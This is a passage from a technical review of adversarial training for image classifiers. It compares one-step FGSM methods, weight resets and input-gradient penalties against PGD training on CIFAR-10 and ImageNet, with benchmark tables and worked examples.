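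It is less clear that concentration causes the collapse. Lunk and colleagues found that L∞ adversarial training generally makes gradients more concentrated, so concentration alone doesn't imply a collapse. Lowering p at a fixed ε also shortens the perturbation. At p = 32, a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can change each by at most 78% of ε, or 6.2/255 when ε is 8/255. That is smaller than the reduced step that helped Andriushchenko and Flammarion, so some of the benefit of lowering p may come from smaller steps. But smaller steps may not be enough, since networks trained with a fixed p of 32 or more could still collapse.

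Mehouachi and Jabari support their explanation by noting that L2 training stayed stable. But that training limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 32/255, about one-fourteenth of what an L∞ attack of 8/255 can reach. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the choice of norm from the effect of the perturbation's size.

The adaptive method can also collapse, as it did late in training on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04. Its lead is smaller under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it beat N-FGSM, a one-step method that first adds noise to the image, by 12 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack.

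On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, the adaptive method had 19.79% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for FGSM with a random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. At the same budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had instead found that FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. Near the edge of stability, details of the training run seem to determine which method collapses.

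### Weight drift and hidden triggers

Most earlier work recorded the collapse once per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. In one such interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Finer measurements showed that the cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. This order of events fits the view that the loss of linearity causes the collapse.

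A weak attack would have missed it. As ten-step PGD broke the network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the FGSM training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Gradient descent on the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. After the collapse, the FGSM loss no longer tracks the robust loss as it should.

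The proposed fix resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. It builds on a one-step method with two extra penalties that keep the scores on clean and attacked images close. This method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four with resets enabled. But only one of the runs with resets enabled triggered a reset, so only that run tested the idea. When the threshold in that run was 10 points, the reset came one epoch too late, and the final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.94%, compared with 50.61% at 8 points. Resets don't rescue plain FGSM training because the averaged weights drift too.

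*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a trigger pattern. It reports that collapsed networks have universal triggers that distinguish the classes. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation could reveal that label. This would explain why Mądry and colleagues' network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. The paper's proposed remedies also come from work on backdoors and include fine-tuning, reinitialising some of the weights and restraining weights with abnormal values.

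### How close one-step training comes to PGD

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for methods run under the protocol of Pan and Yao. NuAT and LIET are the strongest one-step methods for CIFAR-10 in the original benchmark. All methods shown average the weights during training, and the protocol keeps the checkpoint that does best against PGD on held-out images. This is why plain FGSM doesn't score zero.

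| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 training time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive norm | 46.77% | 24.27% | 1.02 |
| Adaptive norm, noisy start and score penalty | 49.62% | 26.40% | 1.42 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 1.31 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 1.47 |
| Resets to averaged weights | 50.45% | 27.15% | About 1.9 |
| PGD | 50.49% | 26.90% | 3.52 |

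The best one-step methods roughly match PGD on both datasets, so a single attack step can be enough for training at 8/255 if something else keeps the loss close to linear. These safeguards don't always transfer between datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and attacked scores across a whole batch, nearly matches PGD on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain FGSM on CIFAR-100. Pan found that a similar penalty worked well on CIFAR-100 only when it was about three times weaker than on CIFAR-10.

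## Can training on the gradient penalty replace adversarial training?

Training on the gradient penalty can replace adversarial training in some networks, with a modest loss of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a vision transformer with smooth activation functions on clean ImageNet images, penalising the L1 norm of the input gradient. It reached 92% of the robust accuracy of three-step PGD training and took 63% of the time per batch. The same kind of penalty failed in a ReLU network, and even in the transformer, robust accuracy fell further below that of PGD training as the perturbation budget grew.

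### Differentiating through the input gradient

To train on L(x) + λ‖g‖₁ directly, one needs the derivative of the gradient norm with respect to the parameters. Double backpropagation, which dates from 1991, computes it exactly wherever it exists:

1. Run a forward pass at the clean image to get L(x).
2. Run a backward pass to the input to get g, recording every operation along the way.
3. Compute L(x) + λ‖g‖₁.
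4. Backpropagate from this number to the parameters, through both the forward pass and the recorded backward pass.
5. Update the parameters.

Training with the gradient penalty uses no adversarial images. On eight GPUs, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 1.85 seconds per batch with this method, compared with 0.75 seconds for normal training and 2.94 seconds for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

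Their objective was 0.8 L(x) + 1.2ε‖g‖₁ with ε = 4/255. Dividing by 0.8 gives L(x) + 1.5ε‖g‖₁, which is the first-order formula for a budget of 6/255. They therefore trained for a larger budget than the 4/255 they tested.

### The finite-difference estimate

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks. They estimated the penalty from two values of the loss instead, and they penalised the squared dual norm:

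L(x) + (λ/2)‖g‖_*².

The squared gradient norm comes from a different adversary, who can use a perturbation δ of any size but maximises the increase in loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2s), where s is a constant. On the linearised loss, a perturbation of size t achieves a net increase of at most t‖g‖_* − t²/(2s). This is largest at t = s‖g‖_*, where it equals s‖g‖_*²/2. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant β and s is below 1/β, curvature can raise the largest net increase to at most s‖g‖_*²/(2(1 − sβ)). Like an adversary who shares one budget across the dataset, this one moves images with large loss gradients further than those with small ones.

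For the L2 norm, each update works as follows:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass at x to get L(x) and g.
2. Set u = g/‖g‖₂ and treat it as a constant from here on.
3. Run a forward pass at x + hu, where h is a small step. Finlay and Oberman used 0.01.
4. Estimate ‖g‖₂² as ((L(x + hu) − L(x))/h)².
5. Add the weighted estimate to L(x), backpropagate to the parameters and update them.

For the loss x₁² + x₁x₂ at (1, 2), the gradient is (4, 1), so ‖g‖₂² is 17, while the estimate with h = 0.01 is 17.10. The extra 0.10 comes from the curvature of the loss along u, so minimising the estimate also discourages curvature in that direction. Finlay and Oberman regard this effect as an advantage over penalising the exact gradient norm.

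For L∞ attacks, they replace u with sign(g)/√d, where d is the input dimension. The estimate then approaches ‖g‖₁²/d rather than ‖g‖₁², so their reported λ values for the two norms aren't on the same scale.

The update resembles DataGrad's, but the square in the penalty multiplies the difference between the perturbed and clean parameter gradients by the current slope of the loss. Images where the loss is steeper therefore have more influence on the update.

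On CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. On ImageNet, training took 33 to 34 hours on four GPUs, compared with 20 hours for normal training. That is 61% to 67% longer, somewhat more than the 50% that the paper's introduction gives.

### A bound on the smallest successful attack

Finlay and Oberman justified the penalty with a bound on how far an adversary must move an image. For this purpose they measure the loss as the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct one, so L(x) is negative while the network is right. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, over all images and all perturbations of size up to ε. No perturbation within the budget can then cause an error if

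L(x) + ε‖g‖_* + ω(ε) < 0.

In the most strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 gradient norm was 0.35 and ω(0.5) was about 0.02. For an image with an average gradient, the last two terms of the bound add up to 0.195 at an L2 budget of 0.5. The bound therefore guarantees that the image is robust at this budget if the correct label's probability exceeds every other label's by more than 0.195. For an image with an average gradient in the normally trained network, the same two terms add up to 3.3. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound can't guarantee robustness for such an image.

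The inequality is a theorem, but nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, and the estimate was sometimes too low. For one network at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the estimated bound implied an error rate of at most 55.30%, but their attacks produced an error rate of 58.69%. The published figures are therefore useful indications of robustness but don't guarantee it.

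### How the penalty did in 2019

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 test images with four methods, two of which don't follow the local gradient, and counted a network as fooled on an image if any method succeeded.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.06 |
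| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.15 |
| Seven-step attacks at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.82 |
| Seven-step attacks at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.10 |

The paper calls the penalty competitive and reports that adversarial training is about 5 points ahead, which is correct for the network adversarially trained at 2/255. But the natural comparison at 8/255 is with the network trained at 8/255, which is 12.7 points ahead, although its clean accuracy is 7 points lower.

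On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with the squared L2 penalty and counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's top five. At 2/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 9.79% to 47.21%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.06% to 89.74%. At 8/255, robust accuracy with the penalty was only 4.07%. They didn't have the compute to train an ImageNet network with multi-step attacks, so these results don't show how the penalty compares with that form of adversarial training.

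### The argument from iterative attacks

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, argue that neither a gradient penalty nor one-step training can protect a network against iterative attacks in general. Their argument uses J, the matrix of derivatives of the network's scores with respect to the input, with one row per class. A small perturbation δ changes the scores by about Jδ. Under an L2 budget, this change is largest when δ points along the top singular vector of J, and its size per unit of perturbation is then the largest singular value.

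The standard way to find this vector is the power method, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales it and repeats. A PGD attack works similarly. Its forward pass determines which scores to push, and its backward pass multiplies that choice by the transpose of J. A single input gradient completes only one round, starting from the labels to which the network currently assigns substantial probability, so it may point far from the top singular vector.

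Their theorem makes this precise under three assumptions:

- The network is piecewise linear, and the whole budget around each image lies within one linear region.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity, so every step lands on the edge of the budget and the previous position doesn't matter.
- The adversary maximises a norm of the change in the scores, not the cross-entropy.

Adversarial training is then equivalent to penalising the operator norm of J, the largest change in the scores (measured in the chosen norm) that a perturbation of size 1 can cause.

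The input gradient can be small even when the network has a serious weakness. Suppose a three-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.895 and the two wrong labels 0.1 and 0.005. The correct label's score is constant, the first wrong label's score rises by 1 per unit of x₁, and the second's rises by 10 per unit of x₂. Cross-entropy weights each slope by the label's probability, so the input gradient is only (0.1, 0.05).

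With an L2 budget of 1, a step along this gradient raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.57, and the network still classifies the input correctly. At the new point, the unlikely label has become more probable, so the gradient points almost entirely along x₂. A second step in that direction changes the network's answer and raises the loss to 4.81, compared with the 0.22 given by the first-order formula.

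The scores in this example are exactly linear, so the failure comes from the cross-entropy. The failure disappears at small budgets. With a budget of 0.1, the formula gives 0.122 and the exact robust loss is 0.123. The argument of Roth and colleagues is therefore compatible with the first-order formula, and how much it matters in practice depends on the budget and the network.

Their experiments support the link between PGD and singular vectors. On CIFAR-10, iterative perturbations aligned closely with the top singular vectors, and networks trained with a penalty on the largest singular value were as robust as adversarially trained ones. But the penalty took as much computation as PGD training. They also didn't train a network with a penalty on the gradient norm, so their conclusion about gradient penalties was an untested deduction.

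The evidence on one-step training is mixed. Mehouachi and Jabari tested wide CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. Plain FGSM training gave 0.00% robust accuracy, while their adaptive-norm method, which also takes a single attack step, gave 42.43%.

### An L1 penalty on clean ImageNet images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the missing test of gradient penalties. They started from a normally trained Swin-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, and trained it for another 100 epochs with either the L1 penalty or three-step PGD at 4/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with L∞ budgets.

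| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap grew from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 4.54 points at 4/255, as expected of a first-order method. PGD training might do better at the smaller budgets if it also trained at them. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Against a 100-step PGD attack, the gap stayed below 10 points for every budget up to 32/255.

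Small gradients can also cause gradient-based attacks to miss adversarial examples that exist, so a result like this needs checking. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients. Doubling the number of iterations in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalty-trained network was 63.59% accurate against perturbations computed on the PGD-trained network and 54% accurate against perturbations computed on itself. If the penalty had only made the gradients less useful to attacks, the perturbations from the PGD-trained network should have lowered accuracy more.

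Training on the penalty was also more stable than one-step training. FGSM with a random start collapsed during the same 100 epochs, while training on the penalty did not. By epoch 57, the FGSM network was 52% accurate against FGSM but only 9.78% accurate against 100-step PGD. Even just before it collapsed, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network.

These results show that a gradient penalty can protect a network against iterative attacks at a standard perturbation budget. They don't contradict the theorem of Roth and colleagues, because it assumes a piecewise linear network and Swin-B has smooth activations.

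### Why the penalty failed with ReLU

To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which are smooth but similar in shape. This destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained it for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, using either the gradient penalty or three-step PGD. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255.

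| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | PGD, clean | PGD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy over ReLU by 23 to 24 points with the penalty but by less than 2 points with PGD. All three networks used the same penalty weight, and a weaker penalty might have suited the ReLU network better. The experiment therefore shows only that ReLU fails at a penalty weight that works for the smooth activations.

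A single neuron shows why kinks matter. Suppose its output is max(0, x + b). At x = 0, the slope with respect to x is 1 if b is positive and 0 if b is negative, so lowering b below zero would remove the slope. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero wherever it exists, so a penalty on the slope gives gradient descent no signal to change b.

GeLU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With GeLU in place of ReLU and b = 0.1, the slope at x = 0 is 0.58 and its derivative with respect to b is 0.79. Lowering b by 0.1 should therefore reduce the slope by about 0.08, and the slope does fall to 0.50. The slope changes with b because GeLU's second derivative is nonzero here, whereas ReLU's is zero everywhere except at the kink. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) is about the size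 of this second derivative.

The penalty still gives a ReLU network some training signal, because the slopes also depend on the weights and the cross-entropy gradient depends on the probabilities. But an update can switch neurons on or off, and each switch makes the input gradient jump. The penalty's derivative doesn't include these jumps, so the penalty can rise after a step that should have lowered it.

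Adversarial training avoids most of this trouble because it differentiates the loss, which has corners but no jumps in a ReLU network. The finite-difference estimate does the same once u is fixed, and it can also detect a neuron that switches on between x and x + hu. This may be why Finlay and Oberman got useful robustness from ReLU networks.

Smooth activations aren't enough on their own. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training smooth networks also failed with a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate. A normally trained Swin-B has an average L1 gradient norm of 3,892, compared with 37 for an adversarially trained one, so the penalty is very large when training begins. The team used the AdamW optimiser, started with a very low learning rate and phased the penalty in over five epochs.

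### What the penalty leaves uncontrolled

The penalised and PGD-trained transformers have almost the same gradient norm and curvature at the clean image. Both have an average L2 gradient norm of 0.31. Their average curvature, measured by the largest second derivative in any direction, is 0.79 for the penalised model and 0.75 for the PGD-trained one. The normally trained network has an average gradient norm of 28.7 and an average curvature of about a million. Penalising the gradient therefore also removed nearly all of the curvature, although the objective doesn't penalise curvature directly.

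The two networks differ away from the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient norm and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network as they moved from clean images towards attacked ones. By one measure, its loss also departed from a straight line within the budget by more than twice as much on average. They suggest the penalised network may have overfitted to the clean images. PGD training is less prone to this because it also lowers the loss near the edge of the budget.

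One remedy is to penalise the gradient at attacked images instead. One epoch of this raised the PGD-trained transformer's robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%, but it again requires computing attacks. Another remedy is to penalise curvature directly, but Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, estimate that this makes training about four times slower. They propose a higher learning rate, which they prove lowers curvature with respect to the input under idealised assumptions. But they study whether explanations of a network's predictions stay stable under attack, so it is uncertain how much their method would improve the robustness of the predictions themselves.

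The gradient's direction may matter as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without penalizing the gradients' norm. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They take this as evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness, though this training could also have made the gradients smaller.

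### The comparison in 2026

Larger networks trained with PGD do better than either Swin-B. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for a Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, 10.7 points above the penalised Swin-B. The Swin-L is larger and was trained for longer (300 epochs), so the gap of 4.54 points between the two Swin-B networks is the fairer estimate of the accuracy lost by replacing adversarial training with the penalty. The penalised Swin-B is still above the average of 46.69% that Bunzel finds for the 30 ImageNet models in RobustBench's catalogue.

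On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a network trained with the gradient penalty came within 2.45 points of the robust accuracy of one trained with PGD (39.60% against 42.05%) and was 8 points more accurate on clean images. But their PGD network is a weak baseline. PGD training reached 50.49% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, and several one-step methods there came within a point of that.

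Those one-step methods are the most relevant comparison for the penalty's computation. By the count that gives the penalty five passes per batch, plain FGSM training needs four, two for the attack and two for the update. Safeguards against collapse add computation, but the penalty still isn't clearly faster than a stabilised one-step method. Its advantages are that it needs no attack and didn't collapse in the ImageNet experiment.

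Other recent work changes what the penalty measures or where it applies. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the input gradient with a low-rank expansion of the network. The resulting classifier kept a clean accuracy of 99.53%, but only after extra tuning, because standard optimiser settings had lowered it by 1 to 2 points.

*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes gradient penalties for models that predict how good an image looks to people. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't apply directly to this task because a perturbation can change the correct quality score, so each attacked image needs a corrected score. A gradient penalty is computed at the clean image and can use the original score.
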